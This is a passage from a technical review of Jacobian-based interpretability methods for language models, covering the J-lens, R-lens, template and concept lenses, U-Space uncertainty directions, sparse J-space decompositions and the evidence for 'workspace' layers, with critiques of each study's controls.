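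Rohweder and colleagues tested what each term in the maps does. They used 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city, fitted one map for capitals and another for largest cities, and swapped the subject terms $\beta W s$. The capital map named 12 capitals with either subject term, while the largest-city map named 12 largest cities with its own term and 8 with the borrowed one. Neither map's constant term alone gave the right answer for any country. The constant seems to specify most of the relation, while $Ws$ supplies the information the model has available about the country. If that holds more widely, the J-lens loses little by dropping the constant, since it is meant to read an activation without targeting a particular relation. Some relations can also be decoded without the constant. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that the mean Jacobian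 alone does nearly as well as the full map on relations between word forms.

The same researchers built a narrower J-lens called the entity lens, which averages Jacobians over entities of one type, such as countries, in prompts like "France is known for". They checked how high it ranked the model's answers to questions that weren't used to build it. Across 28 relations, the lens ranked the answers higher where the relation map was more faithful, with a rank correlation of 0.74. The logit lens's correlation on this model was only 0.21. But the logit lens did better than the entity lens on two of the seven models tested, GPT-J and Qwen3 8B, so using the Jacobian doesn't always help.

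One version of the entity lens subtracts the reference entities' activations before decoding, much as one might subtract the average activation from a J-lens readout. This removes whatever the reference entities have in common, including traits the subject shares. For 61 native French speakers, the word "French" had a median rank of 47 when none of the eight reference people spoke French natively, and 665 when all eight did. Without subtraction, the median ranks were 64 and 55, respectively.

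A readout can also be about the wrong entity. For the star rho01 Cnc, the strongest associations included "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC also stands for computerised numerical control.

### An exact matrix for one prompt

Without averaging, a Jacobian can fully describe how a model maps a single prompt to its output. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the whole input doesn't reproduce the output, because it leaves out the constant term of the linear approximation. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) removes this term by changing how the derivative is computed.

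The trick is easiest to see in Swish, a function that many models use in their MLPs. Swish multiplies a number $x$ by a gate, $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$, that also depends on $x$. At $x = 2$ the gate is 0.881. Golden "detaches" the gate, telling the software to treat 0.881 as a constant when it takes the derivative.

| | Value at $x = 2$ | Change from $x = 2$ to $2.1$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swish itself | 1.762 | 0.109 |
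| Ordinary derivative times $x$, or times the change | 2.182 | 0.109 |
| Detached derivative times $x$, or times the change | 1.762 | 0.088 |

The detached derivative gets the value exactly right and the change wrong, while the ordinary derivative does the opposite.

Golden does the same to the attention weights and to the denominator of each normalisation step. Models without bias terms then become linear for that one prompt, and the forward computation stays as it was. If $x_i$ is the vector for token $i$ at the model's input, the predicted output vector is

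$$y = \sum_i J_i^+ x_i$$

with one detached Jacobian $J_i^+$ per token. On Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, the relative error was about one in a million at single precision. A later version, *Equivalent linear mappings of large language models*, reports errors below $10^{-13}$ at double precision.

Golden then applied the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

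$$J^+ = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Each piece takes the input's component along the direction $v_k$, multiplies it by $\sigma_k$, and outputs the result along the direction $u_k$. In the detached Jacobians, a few of the $\sigma_k$ are much larger than the rest, so a few pieces produce most of the output. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The strongest output directions decode to words such as "most" and "one". The input directions decode to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with words with no clear connection to the prompt. In other models, some output directions decode to words related to the Golden Gate Bridge.

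Golden concludes that the models operate in extremely low-dimensional subspaces. The detached Jacobian's low rank and tiny errors are weak evidence for this by themselves, because a trivial matrix can have both properties. For any input $x$ and output $y$, the matrix $y x^\top / \lVert x \rVert^2$ has rank one and sends $x$ to $y$ exactly. Its output direction decodes to the predicted word, yet it contains no information about how the model computed $y$. The detached Jacobian is more informative because it comes from the model's own weights, but separate evidence is needed to show that its directions matter to the model.

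A matrix that is exact for one prompt also doesn't provide a general reading of an activation. In the spider prompt, the words "webs" and "legs" help determine the gate values and attention weights. These are frozen when the matrix is computed, so the step that identifies the spider may be hidden in them. A prompt about honey would need a new matrix, and a direction in the first matrix may not mean the same thing in the second.

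### Attribution to one output

Someone who already has a candidate "spider" component may only want to know how much it contributed to "8". Activation patching answers this by experiment. It replaces the component's activation $h$ with its value $h'$ from another prompt, runs the model again, and records the change in some number $m$, such as the score of "8" minus the score of "6". This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates the change from the gradient, which is a Jacobian with a single row:

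$$m(h') - m(h) \approx (h' - h)^\top \nabla_h m$$

One backward pass gives the gradients for every component, so researchers can screen thousands of components and run the real experiment only on the most promising ones.

Attribution graphs apply the same arithmetic between components. The nodes are typically learned features similar to SAE features, and the weight of an edge is the source feature's activity times the derivative of the target feature with respect to it. Each graph describes a single prompt, and its features have to be labeled by some other method. The J-lens supplies words itself, but doesn't show the path of influence through the model.

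Attribution patching is a first-order estimate, so it fails when the replacement is large enough to open or close gates. Researchers have tried to reduce this error by changing the backward pass, and the same change has also proved useful for the J-lens.

### The R-lens

J-lens readouts are often noise in early layers. Either those layers contain nothing that words can express, or errors pile up as the derivative passes back through the model. Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026), in *R-lens: Making J-lens More Faithful on Early Layers*, suspected the second and refitted the lens with three changes to the backward pass, taken from a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation:

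- It treats the denominator of each normalisation as a constant.
- It treats the gate in the activation function as a constant, as in the Swish example.
- Where a layer multiplies two branches together, it halves the derivative with respect to each.

The earlier function $u = xy$ illustrates the third change. Multiplying its Jacobian by the whole input gave 12 instead of 6, because this counts $xy$ once for each factor. Halving the derivatives gives 6. The R-lens removes only some of the error that comes from multiplying a Jacobian by a whole activation, because it leaves attention unchanged and still averages over texts. The drawback, as in the Swish table, is that the result is no longer the true derivative, so it describes the effect of a small change less accurately.

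Blank and colleagues tested both lenses on five kinds of prompt, including two-step factual questions, misspelled words and the first line of a rhyming couplet. They scored each lens by how often the expected concept appeared among its top ten words, averaged over layers. The R-lens did better on every model except the smallest dense model and the smallest mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Its advantage grew with model size.

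In the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens finds "Japan" at the word "sushi" in layer 2, and the J-lens finds it in layer 14. The J-lens usually finds the concept in a later layer, but sometimes it misses it. For example, at the word "Verona", the R-lens ranks "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranks it below 1,000.

These results suggest that early layers contain readable content. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers removed the intermediate concept's direction from the activations on 30 two-step questions. Removing the R-lens direction lowered accuracy more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction on nearly all models. This is good evidence that the model uses the content, though the test was small and compared different lenses rather than different concepts. Removing the R-lens direction of an unrelated word would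 show how much of the drop comes from general damage to the activations.

The trend with model size also needs some caution. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the collection of fitted lenses that accompanies the post, the researchers tried several sets of rules on two of the mixture-of-experts models and kept the best set for each. One was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the largest model and the one with the greatest advantage. If they chose the rules on the same prompts as the final comparison, some of that advantage comes from tuning that the J-lens didn't receive.

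### Other ways to average

One can also keep the true derivative and change the average. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that for a direction $v$ of length one, the length of $J_\ell v$ is a product of three numbers:

$$\lVert J_\ell v\rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

The first, $a$, is the average size of the effect. The other two lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent the effect is across later positions ($\rho_\tau$) and across contexts ($\rho_c$). In the earlier two-word model, the direction that promotes "eight" in one text and suppresses it in the other has $a = 1$ but $\rho_c = 0$, so its effect averages to zero. Ostrow and colleagues also found that in four open models, the singular values of the average Jacobian differ visibly from those of individual ones. Golden's findings about single prompts therefore don't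 necessarily apply to the J-lens.

The plain average favours effects that stay constant from token to token, such as the topic of a document, over ones that alternate. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses that weight the effect $\tau$ tokens later by $e^{-i\omega\tau}$. At $\omega = 0$ this is the plain average. At $\omega = \pi$ the weights alternate between $-1$ and $1$, so an effect that switches sign at every token adds up in full instead of cancelling. They demonstrated this selectivity on a toy task with hidden states that rotate at known speeds.

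Another variant addresses cancellation between contexts. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes the J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey, which sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and sums the eight matrices using weights that can be negative. In the two-word model, replacing the equal weights with 0.75 and 0.25 would restore a usable direction for "eight", at half strength. The result is still one matrix per layer, so a direction whose effect depends on context gets a single reading that combines its different effects.

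### Concepts longer than one token

All these lenses return single tokens. When the unstated intermediate step in a prompt is photosynthesis, the J-lens can return at most "phot", the word's first token. The method is hard to extend to words that span several tokens, because the probability of the second token depends on the first, so the model has to produce the first token before the second token's probability can be differentiated.

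The Anthropic researchers used their template lens to get around this. Its vectors come from passages that lead up to a word or phrase, so the number of tokens in it doesn't matter. On 126 multi-hop prompts with intermediates of one to four tokens, the J-lens did well on single-token intermediates and much worse on longer ones, while the template lens performed roughly the same at every length. Swapping the template vectors for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German", but swapping the J-lens vectors of the names' first tokens didn't.

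The template lens can only find phrases listed in advance. To find free-form phrases, the Anthropic researchers trained two extra models on top of Claude Haiku 4.5. One turns a phrase into a template vector, and the other, the oracle, generates phrases whose vectors approximately sum to the activation. The oracle's phrases explained 31% of the variance in activations on the assistant's turns, after a correction for covariance. When a user described taking a dangerous amount of acetaminophen, the oracle lens produced phrases about a toxic dosage before the model began to reply.

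*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* proposes the Concept Lens, a method that requires less compute. It takes high-ranking tokens from a J-lens readout as possible first fragments of a phrase. The model then receives the original prompt plus a fragment and completes the phrase. To score a candidate such as "black hole", the method prompts the model to remember the phrase while reading an unrelated sentence about Paris, extracts a vector from the activations on that sentence, and compares it with the original activation. As a check, the researchers split 500 single-token words in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port", and built vectors from the pieces. In 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, the closest J-lens vector was that of the original word.

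The main test used 2,400 prompts that hint at a multi-token concept without naming it. The percentages are the share of prompts for which the concept reached the top ten.

| Model | J-lens | R-lens | J-lens, concept supplied | R-lens, concept supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 61.9% | 91.9% | 95.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.4% | 52.6% | 90.9% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.5% | 55.7% | 98.8% | 90.5% |
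| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.1% | 40.3% | 80.2% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.5% | 61.8% | 83.3% | 81.8% |

The R-lens improves results on all five models when the method has to find the phrase itself, but on only two when the right phrase is already among the candidates. This suggests that it helps mostly by supplying better first fragments. The template lens averaged 21.7% when the right phrase wasn't supplied, largely because its list of 38,400 concepts contained only a quarter of the targets.

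The model has the prompt when it proposes phrases, so its proposals could come from solving the puzzle again rather than from the activation. Given the prompt and the correct first token, it completed the concept 89.9% of the time. Only the scoring step ties the result to the activation. To test this step, the researchers kept the candidates fixed and substituted an activation from a paired prompt, and the ranking shifted towards the paired concept.

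### U-Space

Where the J-lens searches the entire vocabulary, Braun and colleagues use a few chosen words to measure a model's uncertainty. They sort words for doubt into four categories (ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty) and pair each category with words for certainty. For category $c$, they average the J-lens vectors of the two groups to get $\mu_c^+$ and $\mu_c^-$, and take the difference:

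$$b_c = \frac{\mu_c^+ - \mu_c^-}{\lVert \mu_c^+ - \mu_c^- \rVert}$$

The subtraction removes what words for doubt and certainty have in common. Braun and colleagues adjust the four directions to be perpendicular and call the space they span U-Space. Projecting each token's activation onto these directions shows where in a chain of reasoning each kind of doubt arises. The method doesn't need labelled examples or repeated sampling of answers.

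Before building the space, they compared activations from pairs of prompts that differ in one kind of uncertainty but never mention it. The J-lens decoded the difference for ambiguity as "ambiguous" and the difference for conflicting evidence as "controversial". The categories therefore correspond to differences in the activations.

Each answer's score is the alignment between the activation at the end of the reasoning and the four directions, multiplied by the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions (a standard measure of how spread out they are). On three reasoning models and four benchmarks, the score predicted errors better than established methods. This held after controlling for reasoning length, an important check because wrong answers tend to be longer. Since the score is a product, its success doesn't by itself show how much the Jacobian part contributes.

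The alignment measure also ignores the size of the projection and uses only its orientation. An activation that points equally toward all four kinds of doubt scores 2.63 whether its projection is large or tiny. The intervention is better evidence that the directions affect the model's behavior, because when Braun and colleagues pushed activations along them, the models' answers became hesitant and less confident even on simple questions.

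## Sparse structure found in activations and weights

U-Space is an ordinary subspace, made up of all linear combinations of four perpendicular directions. J-space is a different kind of object, built from the J-lens vectors of the whole vocabulary, which has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, these vectors typically span the entire residual stream, so any activation can be written as a weighted sum of them in many different ways.

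What is small is the number of vectors in use at one time. For a chosen number $k$, J-space is the set of all points of the form

$$a_1 v_1 + \dots + a_k v_k, \qquad a_i \ge 0,$$

where $v_1, \dots, v_k$ can be any $k$ of the J-lens vectors. Each choice of $k$ vectors gives a cone, and J-space is the union of all these cones. The Anthropic researchers call $k$ somewhat arbitrary and usually keep it at 25 or below. The point of J-space nearest to an activation is the activation's J-space component, and what remains is its non-J-space component.

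Three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, show how J-space differs from a subspace. With $k = 1$, J-space consists of three rays. Adding a point on one ray to a point on another gives a point that lies on none of them, whereas a subspace would contain the sum. With $k = 2$, the three cones are wedges that fill the whole plane, so membership in J-space doesn't distinguish one activation from another. Any claim that an activation lies in or near J-space therefore depends on $k$, and on how closely an arbitrary set of vectors could approximate the activation with the same $k$.

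The paper describes J-space in terms of nonnegative combinations, but its formula takes the union of the spans of $k$ vectors, which allows negative coefficients. In the plane with $k = 1$, the formula gives three full lines instead of three rays. An activation pointing directly away from "spider" would then lie in J-space, and its only component would be "spider", with a negative coefficient. If coefficients must be nonnegative, the same activation is a distance of 0.87 from the nearest ray. The decompositions of Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations use nonnegative coefficients, so they follow the paper's description rather than its formula.

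### Gradient pursuit

Finding the nearest point exactly would mean trying every set of $k$ vectors. With 100,000 tokens and $k = 25$, there are about $10^{100}$ such sets. The Anthropic researchers instead use gradient pursuit, a greedy method that adds one vector at a time:

1. Start with no vectors, so the remainder is the whole activation.
2. Take the inner product of the remainder with every J-lens vector and add the vector with the largest positive result.
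3. Adjust the coefficients of the chosen vectors in the direction that reduces the error fastest, going as far as the error keeps falling. Set any negative coefficient to zero.
4. Compute the new remainder and go back to step 2, until there are $k$ vectors.

For example, take three J-lens vectors of length one: "spider" is $(1, 0, 0)$, "spiders" is $(0.96, 0, 0.28)$ and "legs" is $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The activation is $(2.6, 0.8, 0)$, which is twice "spider" plus "legs". Its inner products with the three vectors are 2.6, 2.5 and 2.2, so an ordinary readout ranks "spider" first, "spiders" second and "legs" third.

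| Step | Coefficient of "spider" | Coefficient of "legs" | Length of remainder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add "spider" | 2.60 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Add "legs" | 2.60 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Adjust again | 2.22 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Adjust again | 2.22 | 0.87 | 0.17 |

Further adjustments bring the coefficients to 2 and 1. The method never adds "spiders", because once it has accounted for "spider", the remainder has nothing left in that direction. A sparse decomposition is therefore usually less repetitive than the top of a readout.

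The greedy choice can be wrong. If the vocabulary also contained a word whose vector lay between "spider" and "legs", the method would pick that word first. The Anthropic researchers saw something similar when they decomposed activations on an arithmetic problem. Around the layers where the intermediate result 21 was forming, the decomposition also returned incorrect nearby numbers such as 26 and 29.

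The method works on any direction in the residual stream, not only on activations. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses gradient pursuit to write directions as nonnegative combinations of a few J-lens vectors. It also lists the tokens whose J-lens vectors have the highest and lowest inner products with each direction. This list is useful because the nonnegative combinations can't show which words a direction makes less likely.

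### The number of active vectors

Adding another vector nearly always improves the fit a little, even if the vector is random. The Anthropic researchers therefore ran the decomposition on Sonnet 4.5 twice, once with the J-lens vectors and once with equally many random directions. They counted J-lens vectors as active until the next one improved the fit by less than the next random direction did. This count is close to zero in the first third of the layers, then rises to a plateau of about 25 in the median case, though it varies with the context.

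With that number of vectors, J-lens vectors explain at most 10 percentage points more of the variance in activations than random directions do, in the five workspace layers tested. The paper also describes 10% as the limit on J-space's total share, but this figure leaves out the share that random directions explain, so the total must be somewhat larger. The difference could be considerable. In a hypothetical model with 4,000 dimensions and 100,000 random directions, the 25 directions that best fit a random activation would reproduce roughly 8% of its squared length.

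The random control rules out the possibility that any large vocabulary would fit. But activations vary much more along some dimensions than others, and the control may not account for this. If J-lens vectors favour those dimensions and the random directions are spread evenly over all dimensions, J-lens vectors will fit better whether or not they represent concepts. Random directions with the same covariance as the activations would be a stricter control.

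Sparse autoencoder features also suggest that J-space is a small part of what the model represents. For each feature, the researchers computed the score its direction gives to every token and measured how sharply the scores peak on a few tokens. They excluded features that mainly promote the next token. The remaining features with sharply peaked scores make up at most about 15% of the dictionary at any layer. One responds to numeric limits and ranges, and its highest-scoring words are "limits" and "limit" in several languages. Features with flat scores mostly track form, such as the loop variable in a countdown loop or the first digit of a page range in a citation.

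In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare the figure of 25 active vectors with the three or four items that most estimates give for human working memory. They argue that decoding into tokens probably inflates the count, because several of the words may name aspects of one object or scene.

### How many words a position holds

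The Anthropic researchers measured how many words the J-lens detects at once, using lists of 80 words separated by commas. They applied the lens at each comma and counted a word as present if it ranked in the top 25 in any workspace layer. When the words were unrelated, about six of the words the model had already read were present at any comma. That number stayed flat as the list went on, with older words dropping out as new ones appeared. At a single layer, 79% of the way through the model, only one or two were present.

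Related words behaved differently. After the word "shark", the readout contained "whale", "fish" and "submarine". With a list drawn from one category, nearly all 80 words appeared in the readout within the first few items, including words the model hadn't read yet. The model can't be remembering words it hasn't read, so the readout must reflect the category, which the lens can only show through its member words. This supports Dehaene and Naccache's suspicion about the count of 25. Part of the effect comes from pooling, since no single top-25 list can contain 80 words.

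When the list changed category, the old words quickly disappeared from the readout. After eight animal words, a single color word was enough to replace most of the animals with colors. Within a category, though, words stayed in the readout long after the model had read them, so reading more tokens doesn't by itself remove them.

Competition also depends on what the model is doing. In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to copy a sentence while thinking about two things. Two unrelated concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, shared positions about as often as chance would predict. When one was present at a token, the probability that the other was too was 0.46, against 0.53 in a control that took the two from separate prompts. A concept and the answer to a sum rarely shared a position (0.09, against 0.29 in the control). Adding the second task also reduced how often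 the answer appeared near the top of the readout anywhere in the sentence, from 95% to 72%.

These limits apply to the readout at one position. Attention can retrieve information from any earlier token, so the model can still use a word that has dropped out of the readout at a comma.

### The workspace layers

The number of active vectors rises about a third of the way through Sonnet 4.5's layers, and several other measurements change at about the same depth.

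| Measurement | First third | Middle | Last few layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity of J-lens vectors between layers | One block | One long block | One small block |
| Excess kurtosis of readout scores | Near zero | Higher | Falls |
| Persistence of the top word across positions | Near chance | High | Falls towards chance |
| Share of dimensions the J-lens vectors occupy | Small | Large | Rises further |
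| Match with the model's next token | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps |

The similarity measure, centered kernel alignment, tabulates how similar every pair of J-lens vectors is within each layer, then compares the tables between layers. Two layers count as similar if, for example, "spider" is close to "ant" and far from "Tuesday" in both. Excess kurtosis is zero for a bell-shaped distribution and large when a few scores are far above the rest, so a value near zero suggests that the readout is noise. Persistence is how often the top word at one token is also the top word a few tokens later, compared with how often this happens when positions are shuffled.

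From these results, the Anthropic researchers place the workspace layers between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. Below that band the readouts are mostly uninterpretable, and above it they become predictions of the next token. The researchers sampled only 25 evenly spaced layers, which makes the edges of the band look sharper than they are. In some other models, the transitions are more gradual.

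The J-lens vectors collapse into a small linear subspace only in the early layers, where their readouts mean little. In the workspace layers, they spread over most of the available dimensions, and the structure there is sparse rather than low-dimensional.

All five measurements rely on the same averaged Jacobians, so they aren't independent. If the averaging fails in early layers and leaves a matrix that maps every input to the same few directions, every row of the table could change at once. The researchers acknowledge this and ran an experiment that partly avoids the lens.

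### Blended inputs

The experiment gives the model an ambiguous word. Before the first layer, a language model replaces each token with a fixed vector called its embedding. The researchers replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two,

$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A,$$

in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences and moved $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. At each layer they recorded the activation $h_\alpha$ at the position of the blended word and measured how far it had moved from country B towards country A:

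$$s(\alpha) = \frac{(h_\alpha - h_0)^\top (h_1 - h_0)}{\lVert h_1 - h_0 \rVert^2}$$

This number is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A, and computing it doesn't involve the J-lens. In early layers it rises smoothly with $\alpha$, so a half-and-half mixture gives an activation about halfway between the two. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stays close to 0 or 1 and switches abruptly when $\alpha$ crosses a threshold.

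An average of one half could mean either that every activation lies between the two countries or that half of the activations match each country. To distinguish these cases, the researchers looked at individual trials for the most ambiguous mixture of each pair. In early layers, most values lie near one half. About halfway through the model, the values for the part of the activation along the two countries' J-lens vectors have split into two groups near 0 and 1, while many trials still have intermediate values for the non-J-space part. Somewhat later, the non-J-space values have split too.

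This is good evidence that something changes in the model itself and not only in the lens. It is weaker evidence for a boundary at 38% of depth. The change in $\alpha$ needed to move $s$ from 0.1 to 0.9 falls steeply between about 21% and 42% of depth, so the sharpening is well under way before the readouts become meaningful. The test also concerns a word the model has just read. A concept the model has to infer, such as the spider in the web-spinning prompt, might form at a different depth.

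Blended embeddings are also inputs that a model never receives in normal use. Dehaene and Naccache suggested a more natural form of ambiguity, in which a multimodal model is shown an image at varying contrast. Their first draft called for evidence of such all-or-nothing switching, and the blended-input results came after it. They regard these results as pointing to a system with limited capacity, but say it's unclear whether its limits resemble human ones.

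### Are the early layers empty?

The Anthropic researchers leave open whether the readouts in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers are meaningless because of the model or because of the lens.

Early activations affect the output. Yan and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, the total squared size of the individual Jacobians is greatest in early layers and declines with depth. But Sonnet 4.5's average Jacobian retains only a few directions from its early layers. If Sonnet 4.5 is similar to Qwen3-8B, its early activations have strong effects that vary from text to text and largely cancel when averaged. This would explain why the lens fails in early layers even if those layers contain useful information. Yan and colleagues attribute the failure to approximation errors instead.

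In open models, the R-lens found usable concepts in earlier layers than the J-lens did, which also suggests that the J-lens misses some concepts present in early layers. Nobody has shown the same for Sonnet 4.5.

The failure may still be informative. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) argues that where the J-lens stops working can depend on the architecture, because the lens isn't trained on a decoding task. Together with the blended inputs, this suggests that something in the model does change at around a third of its depth. But the layers before that point already have content, so an empty readout there is poor evidence that a concept is absent.

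### Amplification and relay in the weights

If many parts of the model use J-space, its weights should treat J-lens vectors differently from other directions. The Anthropic researchers tested this first on the MLP blocks. They fed a unit vector $v$ from layer $\ell$ into the next block and compared the size of the output with the median size for random unit vectors $r$:

$$\mathrm{gain}(v) = \frac{\lVert \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell+1}(v) \rVert}{\mathrm{median}_r\, \lVert \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell+1}(r) \rVert}$$

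The gain of J-lens vectors is about 1 in the early layers, rises to roughly 10 in the workspace layers, and falls again near the end. The output directions of individual neurons in the previous layer have a gain of about 1 throughout. The gain is only a rough guide to normal operation, because it is measured by giving an MLP block $v$ alone, and the block's response to $v$ depends on what else the activation contains.

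The researchers also matched each neuron's input weights against a pool of equal numbers of J-lens vectors and neuron directions from the adjacent layer. The closest match is a J-lens vector for about 15% of neurons before the workspace layers and 60% to 65% within them. The connections to J-lens vectors are therefore spread over many neurons, which can't be inferred from the gain alone.

Each attention head applies a fixed matrix $W_{OV}$ to the information it carries between positions. A head that relays J-space well should make J-lens vectors large and keep them recognizable. If $v_i$ is the vector for "spider", then $W_{OV}v_i$ should resemble $v_i$ more than it resembles the vector for any other word. The researchers scored every head on both criteria and chose the top 1% of heads in the workspace layers. They then repeated the selection for other sets of directions, and the heads chosen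 for J-lens vectors scored clearly higher than those chosen for any other set.

When researchers removed the J-lens relay heads, 67% of the top 25 words in the readout survived at the most affected layers, compared with 86% when they removed random heads from the same layers. The model's top next-token prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. In a test where researchers insert a concept into the user's message and ask the model what it detects, removing the relay heads lowered the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09, while removing random heads didn't lower it.

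The drop in reports is the most convincing part of the weight evidence because it concerns the model's behavior rather than how its matrices align. However, the inserted concept was itself a J-lens vector, and the researchers had chosen the heads for their ability to copy such vectors. Removing random heads is also a weak control. Removing heads that copy some other kind of direction equally well would show whether the effect is specific to J-space or would follow from removing any heads that copy strongly.

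### How much of this follows from the definition

A J-lens vector represents a word's sensitivity to changes at an earlier layer, so it would be odd if later layers ignored it. The size of the built-in effect is harder to judge. If $u$ is the word's unembedding row with the gains folded in, its J-lens vector is $d = J^\top u$. A small push along a unit vector $v$ changes the word's score, on average, by

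$$u^\top J v = d^\top v.$$

Among all directions $v$ of the same length, $d^\top v$ is greatest when $v$ points along $d$. If a direction $n$ has no effect on later layers on average, so that $Jn = 0$, then $d^\top n = 0$. No J-lens vector therefore has a component along $n$, whereas a random direction usually has a substantial one.

Suppose a residual stream has 100 dimensions, and the later layers multiply one of them by 10 and leave the other 99 unchanged. They stretch a random unit vector by a factor of about 1.4 (root mean square). Passing a target $u$ with equal parts of all 100 dimensions back through the Jacobian gives a vector that leans heavily towards the strong dimension. The later layers stretch this vector by a factor of 7.1, about five times as much as a random one, even though $u$ has nothing to do with words.

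Ostrow and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a mathematical analysis of the lens. They show that it is biased toward directions that behave like leading Lyapunov modes, the directions in a dynamical system along which small disturbances grow fastest. They argue that this bias explains the earlier empirical results, whether or not the features form a workspace.

The definition of J-lens vectors can't fully explain why MLP blocks amplify them. J-lens vectors in the early layers have the same definition, yet the next MLP block amplifies them no more than random vectors. The definition also covers all later layers together and doesn't require any particular block to respond strongly. However, the comparison with early layers assumes that the J-lens vectors there are meaningful, and their noisy readouts give reason to doubt that.

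The Anthropic researchers' control with sparse autoencoder features is more informative because an autoencoder learns its directions without using the Jacobian. The features most aligned with J-space had the highest gain, while the least aligned half had a gain near 1. In the early workspace layers, the most aligned features even had a higher gain than the J-lens vectors themselves. But the researchers used the J-lens to decide which features were aligned, ranking them by how sharply their scores peaked on a few words. A direction with almost no average effect on the output is unlikely to produce a sharp peak, so this ranking brings back some of the circularity, though less than ranking by effect would, because it ignores the overall size of the scores. Sorting the features by another criterion, such as whether people judge them to represent abstract concepts, would remove the lens from the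 comparison.

Another control, used for the attention heads, applies the same random rotation to all the J-lens vectors, which preserves their lengths and the angles between them. A head that relayed the J-lens vectors because of this geometry would relay the rotated ones just as well. No head did, which rules out geometry as the explanation. The control doesn't address circularity, because the rotation also destroys the connection to later layers by which J-lens vectors are defined.

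The 100-dimensional example suggests a more direct control, which is to replace the unembedding rows with random vectors, pass those back through the same averaged Jacobian, and measure the gain. If the gain were also about 10, the amplification would be a property of the Jacobian and have little to do with words. If it were well below 10, the excess gain of the real unembedding rows would be evidence that the model's weights favour directions that correspond to words.

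## Tests of whether the readout names the right intermediate step

A readout helps only if it contains the right words, even if the model's weights favour J-lens vectors. One way to check is to give a model problems whose intermediate step is known, decode its activations, and look for the word for that step. Such tests don't show whether the model relies on the step.

### Six sets of prompts with a known intermediate

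The Anthropic researchers assembled six sets of prompts, called multihop, association, multilingual, order of operations, poetry and typo. Each prompt has a known but unspoken intermediate step. The researchers applied the lens at one chosen token position per prompt and used only concepts with single-token names. In the poetry set, for example, the position is a newline, where the model may already have planned the rhyme for a line it hasn't written yet.

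A concept counts as recovered at $k$ if it is among the top $k$ tokens at any layer, and pass@$k$ is the share of concepts recovered. To get a single number for each lens, the researchers plotted pass@$k$ against $\log k$ and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. If $r_i$ is the best rank that concept $i$ reaches at any layer, and $K$ is the largest $k$ in the plot, the area works out to

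$$\text{score} = \mathrm{mean}_i\left[1 - \frac{\log r_i}{\log K}\right],$$

where a concept that never reaches the top $K$ contributes zero. With $K = 1{,}000$, a best rank of 1 earns 1 point, rank 10 earns 0.67 and rank 100 earns 0.33. Moving a word from tenth place to first therefore counts as much as moving it from hundredth to tenth.

The J-lens came first on all six sets, followed by the logit lens and then the tuned lens.

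| Prompt set | J-lens's lead over the logit lens | Tuned lens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multihop | Modest | Last |
| Association | Modest | Last, recovers almost nothing |
| Multilingual | Large | Last |
| Order of operations | Large | Last |
| Poetry | Large | Last, recovers almost nothing |
| Typo | Large | Last |

The J-lens's modest lead on multihop prompts probably understates the difference between the two lenses, because the score keeps only the best layer and so doesn't penalize the logit lens for finding a concept late. In a layer-by-layer comparison, the J-lens began to recover intermediates between about 38% and 58% of the model's depth, where the logit lens largely failed. The logit lens started finding them from about 62% onwards, and the two readouts converged.

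The score also ignores consistency, because it keeps only the best layer. With $K = 1{,}000$, a lens scores 1 if it ranks the concept first at one layer and returns nonsense at the other 24. A lens that ranks the concept second at every layer scores 0.90, although most people would find it more useful.

### Why the tuned lens skips ahead

*Verbalizable Representations* compares the J-lens, logit lens and tuned lens on one multihop prompt. The J-lens gives "color" in the early workspace layers, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens gives "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below 58% of depth it returns fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens goes straight to the answer, giving "red" from 38% of depth onwards.

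The researchers think the tuned lens uses early activations to identify what kind of token the answer will be, then returns the most likely token of that kind. If so, "red" at 38% doesn't mean that the model has computed the answer by then. Where the J-lens shows only "color", a trained decoder can do quite well by returning a common colour. A prompt whose answer is an unusual colour would show whether the tuned lens is decoding the answer or just returning a common colour.

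This also explains why the tuned lens recovers almost nothing on the association and poetry sets. Their readout positions are a period and a newline, respectively, where the next token carries little information about the content. On the poetry example, the tuned lens returns whitespace.

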